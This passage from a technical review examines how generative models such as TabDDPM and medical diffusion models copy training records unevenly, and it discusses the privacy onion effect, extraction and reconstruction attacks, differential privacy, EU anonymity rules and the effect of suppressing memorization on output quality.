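The paper's larger reductions come from DynamicCutMix, which adds a technique from the 2024 paper. After removing the high-scoring rows, it creates extra training rows by swapping some columns between two rows of the same class. With TabDDPM, the ratio fell to 15.79% on Default, 24.24% on Shoppers and 26.27% on Adult. Mixing without removing any rows gave 16.76%, 25.56% and 27.55%. Removing rows thus lowered the ratio by only about one more percentage point on each dataset, and this clearly exceeded the variation between runs only on Adult.

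The result on Shoppers also depended heavily on the settings. The ratio was 24.24% with a warm-up of 2,000 epochs, 28.11% with 2,100 and 29.69% with 2,200. Removing 5% of the rows instead of 10% gave 28.43%, and removing 20% gave 29.40%. All four alternatives were worse than mixing alone. Fang and colleagues treat the warm-up length as a choice to make for each dataset. If they chose it after seeing the ratios, 24.24% is better than a developer could expect on a new table.

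### Whether the record or the model decides

Fang and colleagues tested whether the same records are at risk in every model, which would let a developer find and remove them just once. They removed the rows that TabDDPM had scored highest and trained CTGAN and TVAE on the rest. On Adult, this cut CTGAN's memorization ratio by 9.09%, compared with 23.75% when they removed the rows that CTGAN itself had scored highest.

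These experiments used the version with mixed rows, so the fair comparison is with mixing alone. All figures are memorization ratios in percent.

| Table | Model | Mixing alone | Plus removal by the model's own scores | Plus removal by TabDDPM's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | CTGAN | 12.87 | 12.47 | 12.69 |
| Default | TVAE | 16.42 | 16.32 | 16.54 |
| Shoppers | CTGAN | 19.06 | 18.71 | 18.58 |
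| Shoppers | TVAE | 20.81 | 20.30 | 19.54 |
| Adult | CTGAN | 19.80 | 16.53 | 19.71 |
| Adult | TVAE | 29.39 | 26.11 | 28.68 |

For CTGAN on Adult, almost all of the 9.09% came from mixing. Choosing rows by TabDDPM's scores lowered the ratio by a further 0.09 points, while choosing them by CTGAN's own scores lowered it by 3.27 points. The difference was similar but smaller for TVAE. On Shoppers, TabDDPM's scores did slightly better than the models' own, but the differences are within the variation between runs.

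The Adult results are also the closest substitute for the missing random baseline. Removal by either set of scores cut a tenth of the rows, so the size of the table can't explain why CTGAN's own scores worked better. This is good evidence that the choice of rows matters for CTGAN and TVAE, and that the right choice on Adult depends on the model. It doesn't show whether the difference comes from the model's design or from chance in a particular training run. Scores from a second CTGAN run with a different random start would help separate the two.

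Photographs give much stronger evidence that the record itself affects whether it is copied. In the 2023 study *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a diffusion model copied 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, while a GAN trained on half of the collection copied 361. Both models copied 244 of the same images, compared with about 10 expected by chance. A diffusion model learns by restoring training images, while the generating half of a GAN never receives them directly, so a shared quirk of the two training methods is unlikely to explain the overlap.

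The overlap doesn't show which property of the images led both models to copy them. Some of the images have near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, which would make both models more likely to copy them. When the researchers removed near-duplicates and retrained the diffusion model, it still copied 986 images, so repetition is probably not the only cause. They also used the same similarity measure for both models, so any bias in the measure towards certain images would increase the overlap.

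The overlap shows which images both models copied at least once, but not whether they copied the same ones most often. A record's properties could determine whether it is at risk of being copied at all, and the model could determine how often it is copied.

### The privacy onion effect

Removing the records most at risk can put others at risk. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this for image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They used 200,000 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how easily a membership inference attack could detect each of the 50,000 images. They then removed the 5,000 easiest to detect and repeated the process.

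With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the attack originally detected 1.5% of the 50,000 training images. After the model was retrained without 5,000 of them, the attack detected 0.6% of the remaining 45,000, up from 0.1% before the removal. Removing images had therefore exposed some that the attack had previously missed.

Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause. Carlini and colleagues also tested whether the removed images had been using up the model's capacity. They replaced them with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labeled images, and the remaining images were as exposed as without the replacements, so capacity wasn't the cause either.

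The effect was local. For ten images that had become much easier to detect, removing only the 25 most influential training images produced more than half of the increase. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a few nearby images that are more extreme can hide an image, which becomes an outlier itself when they are removed.

A classifier doesn't generate copies, so this result need not hold for generative models. Borkar and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL in 2025. When they retrained the model without any of the email addresses it had produced and repeated the same prompts, it produced new ones. After four rounds of removal it produced no more, although other prompts might have revealed some. The newly exposed addresses had already been relatively predictable for the original model, much like the first group, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

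Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, unlike in the classifier experiment. This suggests that any change to the data may cause a model to reveal a few borderline addresses. As a control, Borkar and colleagues retrained five models on the unchanged data, which revealed fewer addresses than the models trained after removal. But the control models kept the original starting parameters and data order, so they differed only because of small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. Reshuffling the full dataset would have been a stronger control.

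*Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) reports a result closer to the original. Retraining a language model without its most exposed samples made some previously safe samples more exposed, while removing random samples caused no significant shift.

For diffusion models, the evidence is indirect. After Fang and colleagues removed the most-copied fifth of the Adult rows, copying appears to have moved to other rows. This resembles the onion effect, but the distance-ratio test could produce some of the apparent shift without any change in the model, because removing an output's second-nearest row lowers its ratio.

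When Sule and colleagues retrained models without their ten most-copied photographs, the models ended training with lower memorization ratios. A smaller training set usually leads to more copying, and removing neighbours makes the test more lenient. Both effects would raise the ratio, so other images did not fully replace the missing ten. The researchers didn't remove ten random photographs for comparison. They also give no copy counts for the remaining images, some of which may have been copied more often even as the total fell.

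## What uneven copying means for privacy

Two models with the same memorization ratio can put very different numbers of people at risk. Suppose a hospital trains two models on 10,000 patient records, and 1% of each model's outputs are copies. One model copies all the records equally often, so each output has a one-in-a-million chance of copying any given record. The other copies only ten of the records, and each output has a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying any given one of them.

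After 1,000 outputs, the chance that the even model has copied a given patient's record is 0.1%. For each of the concentrated model's ten records, the chance is 63%, while the other 9,990 patients face no risk. A patient who knows only that the ratio is 1% can't tell which of these chances applies to them.

### How many records appear

Let p_i be the chance that one output copies record i. If the outputs are independent, all N of them miss the record with probability (1 − p_i)^N. The expected number of different records copied at least once is therefore

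records exposed = sum over all records of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

| Outputs | Records exposed by the even model | Records exposed by the concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 950 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 10 |

If the hospital releases a single table of 1,000 synthetic rows, the two models expose similar numbers of patients. If the hospital instead runs a public service that generates a million rows, the even model exposes most of the patients. The concentrated model still exposes only ten, though it copies each of them about 1,000 times.

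Real models probably lie between these extremes. Suppose ten records account for half of a model's copies, and the other 9,990 share the rest equally. An audit of 10,000 outputs would find nearly all of the ten but only about 50 of the others. After a million outputs, the model would have copied about 3,900 of the others, so the audit would have missed most of the people at risk.

If the hospital retrained the model without the ten records, the ratio might halve while thousands of patients remained exposed. Removing them could even put other records at risk, as in the privacy onion effect.

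The audit's results can be used to estimate how often further outputs will copy records it hasn't yet found. A method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates this rate by dividing the number of records seen exactly once by the number of outputs. Here that gives about 50/10,000, or roughly 0.5%.

Frequent copying also makes copies easier to recognise. People without the training data can't measure how close an output is to a training record, but they have good reason to suspect a copy if the same unusual row turns up 20 times. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* flagged probable copies from Stable Diffusion in much the same way, by looking for near-identical outputs.

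### How many attempts a targeted request takes

Someone who wants a particular record can often supply part of it and ask the model for the rest. The relevant measure is then the extraction probability, p_z, which is the chance that one attempt reproduces a given record, or the rest of a passage whose beginning the user supplies.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, work out how many attempts this takes. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n. For the chance of at least one success to reach p, we need 1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p. Taking logarithms gives

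n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

| Extraction probability | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

The first row is a real case, in which Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage. When the model took the most probable token each time, it matched the next 36 tokens but missed the one after, because the correct token was only the second most probable. A test that makes one attempt this way would class the passage as safe. When the model instead sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

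Repeated attempts are a practical threat when the attacker can check the answers. A thief can test a list of candidate card numbers and discard the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues don't propose a single acceptable level of risk, because the right level for a stock phrase differs from that for a card number. They suggest estimating how many attempts an attacker has the resources to make and limiting queries accordingly. However, a limit on each account does little against an attacker with many accounts.

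At the other extreme, someone would need about 7 × 10^20 attempts for an even chance of obtaining the least probable memorized text from *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a memorized passage extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

Extraction probability is a suitable measure of privacy risk when someone targets a particular record. For ordinary use, copy counts are more suitable, because users may never prompt the model with the opening of a record. Copy counts also matter more for a published synthetic table, since its readers see a fixed set of outputs and can't prompt the model.

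### Frequent copies and harmful copies

A high copy count doesn't mean a copy does much harm. Compare two rows in a hospital's table. One describes a man of 45 with high blood pressure, like hundreds of other patients, and the other describes the only patient in the district with a rare disease. The figures below are invented.

| | Typical row | Isolated row |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per output if the row is in the training data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
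| Chance per output if it is left out | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Expected copies in 10,000 outputs | 10 | 0.1 |
| Increase in the chance from including the row | 1.1 times | 10,000 times |

The typical row has a hundred times as many copies, but a model that had never seen this man's data would generate it almost as often, so a reader who finds it learns little about him. The isolated row has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. If it does appear, it almost certainly came from the patient's own record, and the disease and district may be enough to identify the patient.

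Counterfactual memorization, measured as the change in log-probability, is about 0.1 for the typical row and 9.2 for the isolated one.

The measure still doesn't capture harm, which also depends on what the record contains. An isolated row in a table of street lamps could score as high as a sensitive record. The measure can also miss a patient who contributed five nearly identical scans, because leaving out one of them changes the model very little. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that this insensitivity to duplicates makes the measure well suited to finding rare records. For privacy it is a weakness, and it is better to compare models trained with and without everything the person contributed.

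### Copies of patient images

The most direct evidence from medical data comes from Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*. They trained diffusion models on four collections of scans and generated as many images as each training set contained. To detect copies, they trained a separate network to summarise each image as a short list of numbers that changes little when the image is flipped or rotated. They counted an output as a copy if its summary was closer to a training image's than is usual for real images kept out of training.

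They tested two designs, MedDiff and MONAI, on the three-dimensional scans and one design on the X-rays. The last column below was calculated for this report and shows the share of training images that would have at least one copy if the same number of copies were distributed among them at random.

| Scans | Training images | Model | Outputs that were copies | Training images copied | Expected at random |
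|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary arteries | 242 | MedDiff | 91.7% | 43.8% | 60% |
| Coronary arteries | 242 | MONAI | 83.1% | 40.5% | 56% |
| Knees | 904 | MedDiff | 76.1% | 40.2% | 53% |
| Knees | 904 | MONAI | 87.4% | 48.2% | 58% |
| Brains | 1,000 | MedDiff | 37.3% | 24.8% | 31% |
| Brains | 1,000 | MONAI | 51.0% | 30.8% | 40% |
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | MONAI | 54.5% | 32.6% | 42% |

On average, 68.7% of the outputs were copies, and 37.2% of the training images had at least one copy. In all seven cases, the copies covered fewer training images than they would have if spread at random. The shortfall is about what we would expect if each model copied between 42% and 65% of its training images equally often and never copied the rest. The copying was uneven, but not confined to a few patients. Some of the concentration may come from the matching, since hubness can also affect lists of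 numbers like those being matched. But the researchers note that one output can match several training images, which would make the copying look more even than it was.

False alarms can explain only a small part of the totals. When Dar and colleagues ran the test on images that were not in the training data, it flagged 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays as copied.

Many of the copies were inexact. Two experts each graded 50 of the X-ray copies and accepted 44 as copies, but one rated only 6 of those as exact and the other rated 13 as exact. The inexact copies lacked details such as small vessels or foreign objects. The study doesn't measure how many patients someone could identify from the copies, though it cites earlier work that matched X-rays from the same patient.

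Training on more data can expose more patients even as the share exposed falls. Dar and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 X-rays, with the same number of passes through the data. The number of training images copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,300 and then 3,500, while the share fell from more than half to less than a fifth. If they again generated as many outputs as training images, part of the rise comes from having more outputs. But a hospital that published the larger set of generated images would still expose more patients.

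### Reconstructing the missing columns of a table

When the training data is a table, an attacker may already know a person's age, sex and education and want to learn their income or diagnosis. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) compared 14 attacks of this kind on 13 ways of producing a table for release. A typical attack trains a classifier on the released table to predict the unknown column from the known ones, then applies it to the target.

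One experiment used 1,000 rows from the Adult census dataset and gave the attacker every column except whether the person earned more than $50,000. The attacker also targeted people from the same census who were not in the training data. The score gives more weight to rare answers, and guessing scores 50%.

| Method | People in the training data | People outside it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
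| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (predicts columns one by one) | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 |
| TVAE | 63.3% | 63.4% | −0.1 |
| CTGAN | 51.2% | 50.7% | 0.5 |
| Cell suppression (deletes rare rows, releases the rest) | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 |

The scores for people outside the data reflect patterns in the population, such as the link between education and income. The gap between these scores and the scores for people in the data is the extra risk from being included. This gap resembles counterfactual memorization, but it compares two groups of people instead of the same person with and without their record. TabDDPM and Synthpop reveal about the same amount about people outside the data, but TabDDPM reveals far more about the people it was trained on. The gap shows only whether leaving someone out of the data would have protected them, and an accurate guess can still harm a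 person who was left out.

The 13.5-point figure probably overstates the risk for larger tables. When the attacker knew only six demographic columns, the score against TabDDPM fell from 48.6% to 38.9% as the Adult sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. On a US diabetes survey, it fell from 75.1% to 47.7% between 1,000 and 100,000 rows. These are overall scores, but the fall fits the idea that models memorize individuals less when they have more data. On the diabetes data, the score against cell suppression rose from 58.6% to 87.1%, because more rows became common enough to release unchanged.

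Some sensitive columns are much easier to recover than others. In a 1,000-row sample of the diabetes survey, a simple attack that looks up the most similar released rows scored 60.7% for diabetes and 59.1% for stroke, averaged over all the methods. Both scores were more than seven points higher than the scores for people outside the training data. In a table of US businesses with 123 hidden columns, attacks typically improved on the simplest guess by six points. The improvement was 9 to 12 points for a few columns on employee benefits, such as health insurance and retirement plans, but less than two points for receipts and payroll.

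Golob and colleagues also found that the privacy risk from diffusion fell mainly on atypical people from demographically rare groups, while the risk from cell suppression fell mainly on the majority. The diffusion result is consistent with evidence that diffusion models copy typical records first. Outsiders could have guessed much of what a typical record contains, so atypical people can lose more privacy even when typical records are copied more often.

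### When an average looks like guessing

Many privacy audits rely on membership inference attacks. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports scores of 0.496 to 0.502 for synthetic patient data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These averages don't rule out a high risk for a few patients, because an attack that scored 0.99 for one patient in 250 and 0.5 for everyone else would also average 0.502.

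Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, show that such differences occur in practice. They worked with seven collections of medical data, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each collection, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients. They then compared a model's confidence on each record when the record was in its training half and when it wasn't. The score for one record is

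score = Φ((average confidence with the record − average without it) / √(variance with + variance without))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve, and the confidence values are first put on a logarithmic scale. The score is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A patient's score is the highest among their records, since identifying one record is enough to show that the patient took part.

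Overall, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every collection included a few highly vulnerable patients. Their number grew with the size of the model. In a collection of skin photographs, no patient had a score of 0.95 or more under the smallest model, compared with about one in ten under a much larger model that had also been trained on millions of ordinary photographs.

Small groups were often overrepresented among the most vulnerable 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common in that 1% as in the whole dataset. In the mammogram data, findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common.

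These models diagnose patients rather than generate records, so the figures aren't copying rates. Knolle and colleagues expect their method to work on generative models but haven't tested it. Still, the study shows that a low average score is weak evidence that every patient is safe. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) makes the same criticism of average-case tests and describes an alternative that evaluates each record separately by leaving it out.

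Testing for only one kind of attack can also miss people who are vulnerable to another. Golob and colleagues found that membership inference and reconstruction attacks ranked the methods for generating tables in almost the same order, but gave conflicting results for about a third of individual records.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits the risk for each record, including the most unusual one. Take any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record. A method M satisfies differential privacy with budget ε if, for every set S of possible results,

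probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Let S be the set of releases that contain a copy of the isolated patient's row from the earlier example. If the hospital leaves the row out of the training data, a release of 10,000 outputs has about a 0.001% chance of containing a copy by coincidence. With ε = 1, including the row can raise this chance to at most 0.0027%. With ε = 10, the limit is 22%, which is higher than the 10% risk from the unprotected model.

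Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from producing the typical row. It limits only the effect of adding the man's record, and that row would appear about nine times without his data. It restricts the copying that counterfactual memorization measures, regardless of the copy count.

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to limit how far any one record can move the parameters in each training step and to add random noise to that step. Other methods add noise to counts, such as the number of people with each combination of education and income, and build a new table from the noisy counts. If the training itself satisfies differential privacy, the guarantee covers any number of later outputs.

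The standard guarantee protects one record, but a patient may have several. Changing k records can multiply a probability by up to e^(kε), so five scans with ε = 1 allow a factor of 148 instead of 2.7. In experiments by Knolle and colleagues at ε = 1, the attack scores of some patients exceeded the limit for a single record. They recommend setting the privacy budget for each patient rather than each record. For the same reason, the guarantee for one record is weaker when the training data contain near-duplicates of it.

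This protection makes the data less accurate. In a table of California house prices, two methods with ε of 1 or less blurred the columns so much that a model trained on the result predicted prices worse than guessing the average. At ε = 10, the synthetic data was about half as useful as the real data. The loss may be greatest for rare cases. If a model can learn about a rare disease only by memorizing a few patients, as Feldman's argument suggests, protecting those patients also limits what it can learn. Knolle and colleagues expect some trade-off for rare diseases, though they also cite work in which strong protection reduced accuracy only slightly.

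Actual risk can be much lower than the guarantee allows. Golob and colleagues tested six differentially private methods for tables. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 improved the attacks by 6 to 11 points, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed them by less than 4. Even at ε = 1,000, the scores for people inside and outside the training data didn't differ significantly. This is likely because the methods record only simple relationships between columns, so they have little capacity to memorize a person. The finding applies only to these six methods and the attacks tried on them. The US Census Bureau used an ε of about 19.6 for its 2020 data, which in theory allows one person's answers to make a result more than 300 million times as likely.

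Hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools, Knolle told Physics World in 2026.

### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong interest in showing that a trained model is anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, asked them to decide this case by case (Opinion 28/2024). The Board rejected the view that a model is anonymous merely because it consists of numerical parameters.

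The opinion sets two conditions: the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Relevant evidence includes tests of whether the model resists membership inference, reconstruction and the regurgitation of training data.

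Both conditions concern individuals, so a low memorization ratio alone can't satisfy them. The concentrated model in the hospital example has a ratio of only 1%, but it would almost certainly reproduce ten patients' records within 10,000 outputs.

An audit that finds no copies is also limited evidence. If a million outputs contain no copy of a patient's record, an auditor can use the query formula to rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in a million. At that rate, a service that generated a billion outputs would reproduce the record about 3,000 times. Cooper and colleagues similarly calculate that, for language models, detecting a continuation with a 1% probability takes about 300 samples, and reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000. An auditor can avoid this sampling by calculating the probability of exact text directly, but only for the openings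 they think to try.

*Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* concludes that no robust, objective test can establish that a synthetic health dataset differs enough from the original to be anonymous. It describes the legal status of such data as ambiguous under both European law and HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It recommends testing releases with membership inference and attempts to reconstruct sensitive details. It also cites a review which found that most published studies of synthetic data hadn't evaluated privacy risk.

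## What uneven copying does to the quality of outputs

When a model copies a few records into many of its outputs, those outputs vary less than the same number of different records would. This matters even when the data aren't private. A researcher who treats 10,000 generated rows as 10,000 different patients will be too confident in any average calculated from them.

### The effective number of copied records

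Let s_i be record i's share of all the copies, which is its copy count divided by the total number of copies. The effective number of copied records is then

effective number = 1 / (sum over all records of s_i²)

The effective number of copied records is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the copies. Ecologists measure the diversity of species in the same way. If k records have equal shares, the squared shares add up to 1/k and the effective number is k. Unequal shares give a lower number. If four records have 70, 10, 10 and 10 copies, for example, the squared shares add up to 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9, so the copies are about as repetitive as if two records shared them equally.

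The formula also works for all the outputs together if each new output counts as a record that occurs once. The table applies it to 10,000 outputs from two hypothetical models, each trained on 10,000 records. One model copies all its records equally often. The other makes half its copies from ten records and the other half equally from the remaining 9,990.

| Outputs that are copies | Effective number, even copying | Effective number, uneven copying |
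|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 9,760 |
| 30% | 9,170 | 425 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 40 |

At 1%, uneven copying barely reduces variety, although it could expose ten patients. At 30%, an estimate of the share of smokers would be about as uncertain as one from 425 different rows. If the most-copied patients are more likely to smoke than the rest, the estimate will be biased, and generating more rows won't correct it.

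With few copies per record, the formula exaggerates the unevenness. If TabDDPM copied all 28,943 Adult rows at the same rate, its roughly 9,000 copies would give an effective number of about 6,850. The squared shares give the chance that two random picks are copies of the same record, and this includes picking the same copy twice. Excluding those cases gives

effective number = C(C − 1) / (sum over all records of F(i)·(F(i) − 1))

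where F(i) is the copy count of record i and C is the total number of copies. Fang and colleagues show their copy counts only as a histogram, so readers can't calculate the effective number for real tables.

### Too many common features

Outputs can become repetitive even when they don't copy whole records. In their grammar experiments, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models about to start copying overused the most common rules and underused the rarer ones. The researchers call this "slop", a popular term for bland AI-generated material.

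They measured the shift by comparing how often the model used each rule, P, with how often the training set did, Q. For each symbol they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = sum over its rules of P · log(P / Q)

and averaged the result over all symbols. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. Suppose a symbol's four rules have frequencies of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% in the training set, but 55%, 22%, 13% and 10% in the outputs. The divergence is then about 0.01.

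In the experiments, the divergence first fell as the models learned how common each rule was. It rose again as copying began, and the share of outputs that obeyed the grammar dipped at about the same time. The effect was clearest when the unequal rules were below the top level. It should be temporary, because a model that copied every training string equally often would reproduce the training frequencies.

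Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network starts storing individual strings in capacity that had supported the rarer rules. Valid outputs dipped less in larger models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Copying typical strings first would also make common rules too frequent, but it can't explain an excess that begins before the model copies whole strings.

The same shift occurred with the CelebA portraits. The model with 109 million parameters began generating portraits with more common combinations of attributes after image quality had levelled off but before copying was fully under way. A model with 63 million parameters spent longer in this phase. After 125,000 passes through the data, it was still overproducing common attributes and had only begun to copy, while the larger model was well into copying.

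New portraits have no attribute labels, so the researchers used a classifier to label them. On real portraits, the classifier was right 90.6% of the time on average, but only 70.5% for its worst attribute. If it tends to assign common attributes when a portrait is unclear, a drop in image quality could look like a rise in common attributes. This is a bigger concern for the smaller model, whose image quality worsened during the phase.

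### Why the usual image score can miss it

The researchers measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower for better images. An image-recognition network turns each real and generated image into 2,048 numbers, and the score compares the two sets:

FID = |m_r − m_g|² + trace(C_r + C_g − 2·(C_r·C_g)^(1/2))

Here m_r and m_g are the average lists of numbers for the real and generated images, and C_r and C_g are the covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers vary together.

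FID rose during the overproduction phase in the smaller portrait model but not in the larger one. One likely reason is that a modest fall in the number of bald men or people wearing hats changes the averages used in FID very little, and sharper images could offset that change. FID also doesn't penalise copying, so a program that returned random portraits from a large training set would get an excellent score.

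### When to stop training

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data begins to rise while the training loss keeps falling. In the grammar experiments, this point generally came before the rise in divergence, so stopping there would have avoided most of the overproduction. But the two rises can be close together, and a developer who saves the model only occasionally may choose a version that already overuses common features. Counting copies won't reveal this problem, because the model has copied few strings in full. Choosing a smaller model to reduce copying can prolong the period in which it overuses them.

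Held-out loss may also be a late warning. Kaiser and Kollmann report that the gap between a diffusion model's error on training images and on unseen ones grows during training, mostly at intermediate noise levels, but that performance on the unseen images gets worse only after sufficiently long training. A model can therefore treat training images differently from unseen ones for some time before the usual signal to stop training appears.

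### What classifiers lose without memorized examples

Suppressing copying can also reduce quality. The best-known evidence is about classifiers, which, according to Feldman's theory, must memorize some rare examples to be accurate. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by removing memorized images and retraining.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of classifiers on random 70% subsets of the data to estimate each image's counterfactual memorization, which is how much more likely a classifier is to predict the image's label correctly when the image is in its training set. On ImageNet, about 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Removing them from the training data lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

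Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, for memorized training images that strongly helped classifiers recognise a particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Most of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, for which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

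The CIFAR-100 result shows that a few images can matter a great deal, but it doesn't estimate how much performance usually drops when memorized images are removed, because the researchers chose the images for their effect on this test set. The strongest pairs were also nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. In the fairer ImageNet comparison, the extra loss was only about 0.8 points.

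Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar difference for text. Removing the most memorized 30% of a set of film-review sentences lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for random removal.

Neither study shows what a generative model would lose if its most-copied records were removed, because memorizing a label is different from storing the record. The memorized examples in both studies also tended to be atypical. If generative models mostly copy typical records, removing the most-copied ones should do less harm, because many other records share their features.

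Even for classifiers, the link between memorization and accuracy depends on how memorization is measured. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures it by how well a network can predict random labels attached to its training images. These scores didn't correlate with Feldman and Zhang's, which the paper takes as support for the view that memorization and accuracy on new data aren't directly linked. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model combine their features in new ways, which is closer to what an image generator does.

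### Whether generation needs memorization

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, adapted Feldman's theory to diffusion models. For each noise level, they derive a bound of the same form, with the loss in estimating the noise replacing labelling errors. As before, fitting singletons (the only training examples of their subpopulations) poorly adds to the error on new data in proportion to τ. If subpopulation sizes are heavy-tailed, so that many subpopulations have a frequency of around 1/n in a training set of n records, τ is at least of order 1/n.

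Adding noise makes subpopulations harder to tell apart. Suppose two kinds of picture follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 units apart. With noise level a, as defined earlier, the centres are 4√a apart but the standard deviation stays at 1. The table shows how often the best possible guess identifies the right kind.

| Noise level a | Distance between centres | Correct guesses |
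|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 4.0 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 92% |
| 0.01 (almost all noise) | 0.4 | 58% |

Once noise makes two subpopulations almost indistinguishable, they act as one larger subpopulation, so fewer rare ones remain and τ falls. Shah and colleagues conclude that a model needs to memorize only at low noise levels, where it fills in fine details. At high noise levels, where it determines the overall structure of a picture, it can in principle generate well without memorizing.

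This argument is about what good generation requires, which may differ from what models do. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) finds that models memorize most at medium noise levels and tend not to memorize at low or high ones. If models memorize mainly where they don't need to, developers could prevent much of the copying without making the outputs worse. But very different subpopulations may still be distinct at medium noise, so some memorization there could be useful.

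Shah and colleagues used their argument to design a training method. They choose a noise level, make one noisy version of each training picture and keep it fixed. The network trains only on the noisy versions above that level, and on the clean pictures as usual below it. At high noise levels, the network can then memorize only the noisy versions, which don't contain enough information to recover the originals.

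The method was tested on small sets of portraits from the FFHQ collection. An output counted as an exact copy if a separate image network scored it as similar enough to a training portrait.

| Training portraits | FID, ordinary training | FID, new method | Exact copies, ordinary training | Exact copies, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.21 | 15.05 | 47.86% | 29.86% |
| 1,000 | 12.26 | 11.30 | 33.92% | 7.52% |
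| 3,000 | 6.42 | 6.46 | 0.46% | 0.42% |

With 1,000 portraits, the new method cut exact copying by more than three quarters and slightly improved FID, but with 3,000 there was little copying to remove, and the two methods performed almost equally. The clean pictures still matter for quality. When a model trained on 300 portraits used only noisy data at every level, exact copies fell to 10.60% of the outputs, but FID worsened to 27.92.

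These results show that a model trained on a small set can copy much less and still achieve a good FID. They don't rule out a loss of rare features, because FID can miss such a loss. Shah and colleagues don't report whether the remaining copies were spread evenly over the portraits. The same caution applies to *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains a second diffusion model from the first and finds that it copies much less at a comparable FID.

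Copying caused by captions was harder to remove without a loss of quality. When Shah and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on 10,000 captioned pictures, their method alone reduced the average similarity to the nearest training picture only from 0.378 to 0.373. Adding an existing remedy for caption-driven copying reduced this to 0.192, but FID worsened from 18.18 to 20.74.

How much quality is lost also depends on the method. Joo and colleagues found that the more widely they spread the model's attention over a caption, the less it copied but the more quality it lost. At the same similarity to training images, though, their method's pictures scored higher than another method's on how well they matched the prompt and how much people were predicted to like them.

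### Quality after removing table rows

For tabular data, Fang and colleagues measured quality before and after DynamicCut, which removes the 10% of rows with the highest early memorization scores. The table gives their results for TabDDPM in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs. Higher is better for every quality score.

| Score | Default | Shoppers | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | 91.85 ± 6.04 → 86.09 ± 6.48 | 86.74 ± 0.63 → 80.12 ± 4.54 | 94.63 ± 1.19 → 86.84 ± 3.48 |
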